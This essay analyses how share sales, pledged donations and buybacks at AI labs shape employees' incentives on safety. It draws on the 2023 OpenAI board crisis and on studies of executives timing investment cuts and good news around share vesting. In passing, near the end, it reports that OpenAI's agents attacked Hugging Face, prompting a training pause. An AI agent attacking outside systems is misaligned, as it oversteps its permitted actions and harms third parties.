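Some lab employees plan to give away much of their equity, which might seem to remove their personal interest in its price. Anthropic encourages this by matching donated shares with its own. Fore reported that Amodei and his six co-founders have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth because Amodei fears that AI could concentrate wealth enough to "break society".

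Pledging shares to charity differs from selling them, because the donor usually keeps the shares until she donates them, and a match from the lab can make her care even more about their price. Suppose an employee owns $10 million of shares and pledges half of them to charity, with the lab matching her one for one. If the price rises by 10% before she donates, she gains $500,000 and her charities gain $1 million. Without the pledge, she would have gained $1 million. So if she values a dollar for charity at more than half a dollar of her own, the pledge makes her care more about the share price.

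The Anthropic employee who doubted that equity caused much of their bias had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of that equity, the most the company would match. The employee later wondered whether this had been a mistake, because political donations might do more good even without the tax advantages and the match.

To give a candidate $7,000, an employee whose shares cost her almost nothing must sell about $11,700 of them and pay 40% in tax. If she gave the same shares to a charity and the gift were matched, the charity would receive about $23,300. US charities can't campaign for candidates and can do only limited lobbying. Matching and tax rules therefore steer employees' wealth towards research and away from elections, even when they would like stricter laws.

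OpenAI employees have needed the company's permission to donate shares, just as they have to sell them. An employee who wants to fund OpenAI's critics may therefore need its consent to give them shares instead of cash. A tender offer avoids this problem because the lab can't control where the money goes after she sells her shares.

Before joining in 2021, another Anthropic employee tried to deal with the conflict by writing down their conditions for quitting. They resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. This is a sensible precaution, because employees who plan to donate can easily convince themselves that they must protect the share price for the sake of the people their donations will help. But only the employee can tell whether they are keeping the promise.

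### Whether the recipients stay independent

The best argument for these gifts is that they pay for people outside the labs to examine AI. A researcher at an independent institute has no unvested shares, and the lab she criticises can't dismiss her. If early sales and donations fund her salary, they may do more for safety that way than through any effect on the donor's own courage. One early investor in Anthropic takes a similar approach, spending the proceeds of his AI investments on AI safety. He argues that safety work needs more money if AI advances quickly, which is also when his investments would do best.

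His reasoning works well for research that becomes more urgent as AI improves, but less well for campaigns to stop AI development, because their success would make the donors poorer and leave less money for the next campaign. In an online discussion of Anthropic's listing, one critic predicted that the new money would go to technical research the company approved of and leave out people who wanted to shut down the race. Another participant thought alignment research was still worth funding, but agreed that advocacy was already short of money and that one company's outlook shouldn't decide what the whole field worked on.

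Public First's super PAC seems to have depended on Anthropic staff for most of the money it raised in the spring of 2026. Public First's nonprofit arm has broader support. It said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, which promised another $20 million in July. Transformer noted that Bores's opponents accused him of being beholden to billionaires because Public First supported him. The donors' money made it easier to attack him, even if they asked him for nothing.

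Bores and Wiener support legal duties for labs, including Anthropic, so the donors aren't simply funding opposition to regulation. But transparency rules are fairly cheap for a lab to follow, and Anthropic itself favours similar safeguards. A harder test would be whether its employees kept funding a group that campaigned for a law likely to halve the value of their shares.

A group that receives donations can also depend on a lab without anyone trying to influence the group. Suppose a safety institute spends $5 million a year and gets three-quarters of it from Anthropic staff, who donate a fixed number of shares each year. If the share price halves, the institute loses about $1.9 million a year and must lay people off. Its director therefore has a reason to hope that Anthropic grows, and perhaps to hesitate before publishing something that could hurt the company.

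Donors can greatly weaken this link by selling early. If they put five years of support into an independent fund that immediately sells the shares and buys safe bonds, the institute can plan its work without watching Anthropic's valuation. It still has to plan for year six, and a director who expects to ask the same donors for more money may be careful not to offend them. Money from several labs' employees would help an institute that wants to criticise one lab, but an institute that wants to slow the whole industry would need donors whose wealth comes from outside it.

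## Whether a coming sale changes how staff act

A tender offer can influence staff before it pays anyone. An employee who expects several million dollars next month has a strong reason to avoid anything that might make the buyers withdraw. OpenAI's staff were in that position in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman during a tender offer. Nearly all of them threatened to leave unless he came back.

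### OpenAI in November 2023

Thrive Capital invested nearly $130 million in OpenAI earlier in 2023, at a valuation of $29 billion. In October it led a deal to buy shares from staff at a valuation of $86 billion, almost three times as high, according to Fortune (2023). The Information reported that Thrive's group planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other investors. The offer would end in early December, according to Fortune's *A breakdown of the OpenAI “boardroom coup” that ousted CEO Sam Altman* (2023).

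OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose job was to put the company's public mission ahead of profit, dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, saying he hadn't been consistently candid. Greg Brockman, the president, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell shares no longer expected the sale to happen, or thought the price would fall. That night the sale appeared safe again because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back, according to The Information.

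On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it had hired Altman. *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft* (Jones, 2023) described the share sale as all but dead. By then more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned, Fortune (2023) reported. Altman returned as chief executive late on Tuesday, and the sale went ahead at a valuation of $86 billion. Staff had until 5 January 2024 to take part, according to HRKatha.

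### How much the sale can explain

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed Altman, thinks the sale influenced some people. She told The TED AI Show in 2024 that staff heard early on that the only options were Altman's immediate return with a new board of his choosing or the company's destruction. She said some people went along because they were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, and others because they loved their team, feared for their jobs or cared about their work. Toner was describing other people's motives, and she resigned from the board soon after losing this dispute, but she didn't claim that money was the main reason.

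Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, gave money more weight, saying in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that employees naturally wanted Altman back because they all had an interest in the for-profit company. But her explanation is about owning shares and would apply even if nobody had planned a sale.

The sums involved also suggest that ownership mattered more than the sale. During the crisis, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, texted Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that paying OpenAI's staff for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including the vested units of the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Siegler relayed these numbers after the texts emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Even if Thrive's group had bought $1 billion of shares entirely from staff, they would have cashed out only about 4%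 of the $25 billion. The other 96% would also have lost most of its value if OpenAI had collapsed.

The sale mattered more to some employees than to the average one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated at the time that key employees would each hold units worth more than $10 million. Suppose an employee had $5 million in vested units and $200,000 in savings. If OpenAI collapsed that week, she would lose 96% of her wealth. If she had already sold $2 million of her units and kept $1.2 million after tax, she would lose 68% and still have $1.4 million in the bank. A tender offer protects staff in this way only once it has closed. In the weeks before, they still hold all their units and are counting on money that a crisis could take away.

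But many of the people who signed the letter probably had nothing to sell. Only about 400 current and former employees had units from before December 2022, the cutoff for the December 2024 sale. So of the roughly 700 people at OpenAI in November 2023, at least 300 had probably received their first units within the previous year. If OpenAI applied the usual one-year wait, few of those units had vested. Since nearly everyone eventually threatened to leave, a few hundred people seem to have done so without expecting any cash from the sale planned at the time. They still had jobs and unvested units to protect, and could hope to take part in later sales.

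### Loyalty, distrust and Microsoft's offer

Loyalty to Altman could explain why people with nothing to sell signed the letter, and it may well have motivated many engineers who had shared in ChatGPT's success. It explains less well why some senior staff signed. Mira Murati, the technology chief, briefly ran the company after Altman's dismissal and signed the letter. She later testified that he had been "creating chaos" and had told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

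Sutskever testified in the same trial that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before he and the other directors removed Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. By Lightcap's figures, Sutskever's vested units were worth about $4 billion, so a stake that large didn't stop him from voting to remove Altman during a tender offer. Three days later he signed the staff's letter too. The money may have helped change his mind, but so may the prospect that OpenAI would collapse.

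Some employees probably also signed out of fear. Toner said that employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were scared of what he might do to them if he returned. Someone who privately welcomed his dismissal could therefore have signed to protect themselves. Their colleagues' financial stake would have made refusing even harder, because anyone who supported the board appeared to be endangering the sale and everyone's remaining shares.

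The board also gave staff little reason to trust it. It told almost nobody except its lawyers before firing Altman, because the directors expected him to try everything to stop them. Toner did not give detailed examples of his conduct until 2024, when she said that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

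Nadella testified that he couldn't get a straight answer from the board either (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises the journalist Keach Hagey's account, also says that the board failed to persuade executives and employees. This makes the crisis weaker evidence that staff chose money over safety, because an employee who hadn't heard about the inaccurate safety information couldn't have weighed it against her shares.

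Toner testified that Microsoft's job offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threats to leave and gave Altman more leverage. Within a day of Altman's dismissal, Nadella had lawyers preparing a new company for the people who might leave. He offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them, partly to keep them from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News.

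Microsoft estimated that it might have to spend nearly $25 billion to match what OpenAI staff earned and expected to earn there, The American Bazaar reported. Had it paid in full, staff would have lost little in the long run by leaving. But SemiAnalysis guessed that the replacement equity would vest over several years, so staff would have given up cash due within weeks for shares they would get much later. Anyone who mainly wanted the cash therefore had a reason to threaten to leave and hope that the board gave in before they had to go.

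The offer didn't start the revolt, though, since on Saturday staff were already working to bring Altman back. Investors were also involved early. Lightcap's first call after the dismissal was to Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner, and Fortune's reporter understood that one of the venture capital firms, which the report didn't name, had helped draft the staff letter. Thrive, Sequoia and Khosla Ventures all risked losing their investments if Altman didn't return, so they had good reason to help staff pressure the board.

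The pending sale was therefore probably a secondary motive for some employees and no direct motive for many others. Its influence is hard to isolate because staff also had reasons to sign in their other shares, their loyalty to Altman and their fear of him. A case in which staff wanted a safety measure that threatened their sale would be more revealing.

### What executives do when they are about to sell

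Economists have better evidence on chief executives of listed companies. Comparing executives who sell shares with those who don't would be misleading, because an executive who privately expects bad results may sell her shares and cut investment for that same reason.

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016; journal version 2017) avoided this problem by looking at equity due to vest in a given quarter. Companies usually set vesting dates several years earlier, so the dates should have little to do with the company's current prospects. Executives also know the dates in advance and tend to sell more when their equity vests.

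The paper distinguishes an executive's total stake from her interest in the current share price. If she owns α shares, plans to sell a fraction ω of them this quarter and can get a price P, her short-term interest is:

α × ω × P

An employee's short-term interest is the value of the shares she plans to sell. If she owns $10 million of shares and plans to sell a fifth, that interest is $2 million. The shares she will keep for years may give her a reason to protect the company's long-term value.

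Edmans and colleagues found that when the equity due to vest in a quarter was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely values vary), executives sold about $140,000 more that quarter, 16% of the average sale. Growth in spending on research and physical investment fell by an annualised 0.2% of the company's total assets, which is 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. For a company with $10 billion of assets, that decline is a modest $20 million.

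Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts in these quarters, and analysts raised their own forecasts. The executives sold mostly in a short period just after the optimistic announcements. So they seem to have cut spending, told the market about the resulting profits and then sold.

The cuts might still have been good for the companies if executives had been investing too much. Edmans and colleagues looked for other signs of greater efficiency, such as lower operating costs relative to sales, and found none. Boards might also have scheduled the vesting for periods when they expected fewer good investments, but this is less likely because the result held when the analysis included only grants at least two years old. The researchers couldn't directly observe whether the abandoned projects were worthwhile. A follow-up, *The long term consequences of short term incentives*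 (2019), acknowledged that it is hard to show that such actions erode a company's long-term value, even when pay clearly causes them.

The second study, *Strategic news releases in equity vesting months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018), used scheduled vesting months to predict when executives would sell shares. It found that executives released 20% more discretionary news in months when they were likely to sell. All of the increase was in positive news, and the share price rose temporarily. Companies released less news than usual in the months just before and after, which suggests that executives were mostly moving announcements to a more profitable date.

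An AI lab's leaders could bring forward a product launch before investors set the price for a tender offer, or put off a slow safety project until afterwards. This would be hard to detect from the dates alone, because a private lab's managers choose when to hold a sale. Several launches might come before a tender offer only because the lab waits for good news before inviting buyers.

Ordinary lab staff may have at least as much money at stake as these executives. The figures in the investment study imply that the chief executives sold an average of about $875,000 in shares a quarter, or $3.5 million a year. In OpenAI's October 2025 sale, the employees who didn't reach the cap sold roughly $8 million each. If only the size of the payout mattered, those employees would have had a stronger reason than the chief executives to act for the short term.

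Ordinary employees have much less power than executives to influence the share price before a sale. An engineer doesn't set the research budget, decide when to announce a model or give investors a forecast.

Some safety staff have more influence because they control when their managers receive bad news. An evaluator might find a worrying result two weeks before a sale closes. She can easily justify rerunning the test, which may delay her report until after the sale without her falsifying anything. In the news study, executives mainly changed the timing of their announcements, which makes this kind of delay seem more plausible than outright deception. A lab could check its own records to see whether staff report serious problems less often just before a sale and more often just after.

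### Who joins when the shares are worth a fortune

The prospect of selling shares may also attract people who care more about money than safety. Anthropic seems to worry about this. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee, and in August 2026 Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* reported on one question, about a safety decision that sends the stock to zero. Interviewers work from suggested questions instead of a full script, which could explain why some applicants remember a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue.

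The interview question appears to be fairly new. Two former employees told Axios that interviews hadn't included it before. Posts on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, indicate that candidates were asked it in 2025. According to one person familiar with the matter, Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

People who joined Anthropic in 2021, when their shares might easily have become worthless, probably cared less about getting rich than some recent recruits do. But those early employees now have far more to lose if the company slows down. Interviewing new candidates more carefully doesn't solve this problem, because someone can join out of worry about AI and find five years later that nearly all her wealth depends on the lab's growth.

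The expected listing probably attracted Anthropic's recent recruits more than its two tender offers did, since most of them joined too late to sell in either. Those sales may still have encouraged them to apply by showing that employees could turn their shares into cash, and the fast-rising share price was also an attraction. Regular tender offers should matter more to recruits at OpenAI, whose listing keeps being delayed.

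Salary is another possible draw. Fore noted that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to get into Anthropic. Aline Lerner, whose company Interviewing.io sells interview preparation, attributed this to the $200,000 a year that a successful candidate might add to their salary, and didn't mention shares.

Coaching could also make the question less useful, because candidates can learn what Anthropic wants to hear. Suppose 30% of otherwise suitable candidates care mainly about money, and 95% of the others give the preferred answer. If only 30% of the money-minded candidates give it, they will make up about 12% of those who pass. If coaching raises that rate to 80%, they will make up about 27%, close to their 30% share before screening.

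Anthropic's interview process might also exclude some of the wrong people. One candidate said on Blind that they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked that answer. But someone can be unhappy about losing a lot of money and still support the decision that caused the loss. If Anthropic rejects people for admitting this, it will lose some who are willing to say unwelcome things, and a good safety culture needs such people.

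Anthropic's staff haven't yet had to weigh a coming share sale against a decision that would clearly cost the company money. Axios noted that the company had lost government contracts by refusing to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and had limited access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, for safety reasons. It wasn't clear that either decision had cost money overall. After the dispute with the military, Anthropic's Claude app became the most popular in US app stores.

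### A price fixed before a pause

OpenAI's August 2026 buyback suggests how a lab could make a safety decision less costly for staff who are about to sell. The buyback kept the share price from the March funding round, in the same month that the company announced a pause in some of its training. On 18 August, about a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

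Suppose an employee owns $10 million of shares at the March price and plans to sell a fifth of them. A safety pause then lowers the shares' value by 10%. The table shows what she ends up with before tax.

| What happens to the sale | Cash | Value of remaining shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab pays the price fixed before the pause | $2.0 million | $7.2 million | $9.2 million |
| The lab sets a new price after the pause | $1.8 million | $7.2 million | $9.0 million |
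| The lab cancels the sale | None | $9.0 million | $9.0 million |

The fixed price saves her $200,000, but she still loses $800,000 on the shares she keeps, so she keeps most of her financial reason to oppose the pause. If she needs the cash, she should worry much more about the sale being cancelled than about a slightly lower price.

OpenAI's staff also had an agreed price in November 2023, but it didn't reassure them because the deal hadn't closed. The former employees who spoke to The Information thought the investors might withdraw or pay less. A fixed price protects sellers only if the buyer has to honour it. In August 2026 the buyer was OpenAI itself, so no outside investor could back out. But a lab that ran short of money could still cancel its buyback unless it had made a binding promise.

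Fixing the price also removes a reason to rush a launch. Once OpenAI had decided to pay the March price, a successful launch in July couldn't increase anyone's payout in August. But the pressure moves to the period before investors set the price. If staff expect a tender offer at the next round's valuation, a serious fault they find a week before the round threatens both the company's funding and their own payout.

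A fixed price also means that everyone who keeps their shares bears the loss if the sold shares become less valuable. If OpenAI's shares had been worth 10% less by August than in March, the company would have spent $7 billion on shares worth $6.3 billion. In fact, OpenAI was seeking a much higher valuation a month later, so the sellers may have received too little.

None of this shows that the buyback influenced the pause. No report connects the two decisions, and OpenAI's leaders could have ordered the pause whether or not a sale was under way. The lack of a staff revolt in August 2026 also doesn't show that the fixed price kept people calm. Employees faced a two-week pause under the same chief executive, whereas in 2023 they thought their company might disappear within days. Hundreds of them had also just signed *Pacing the Frontier*.
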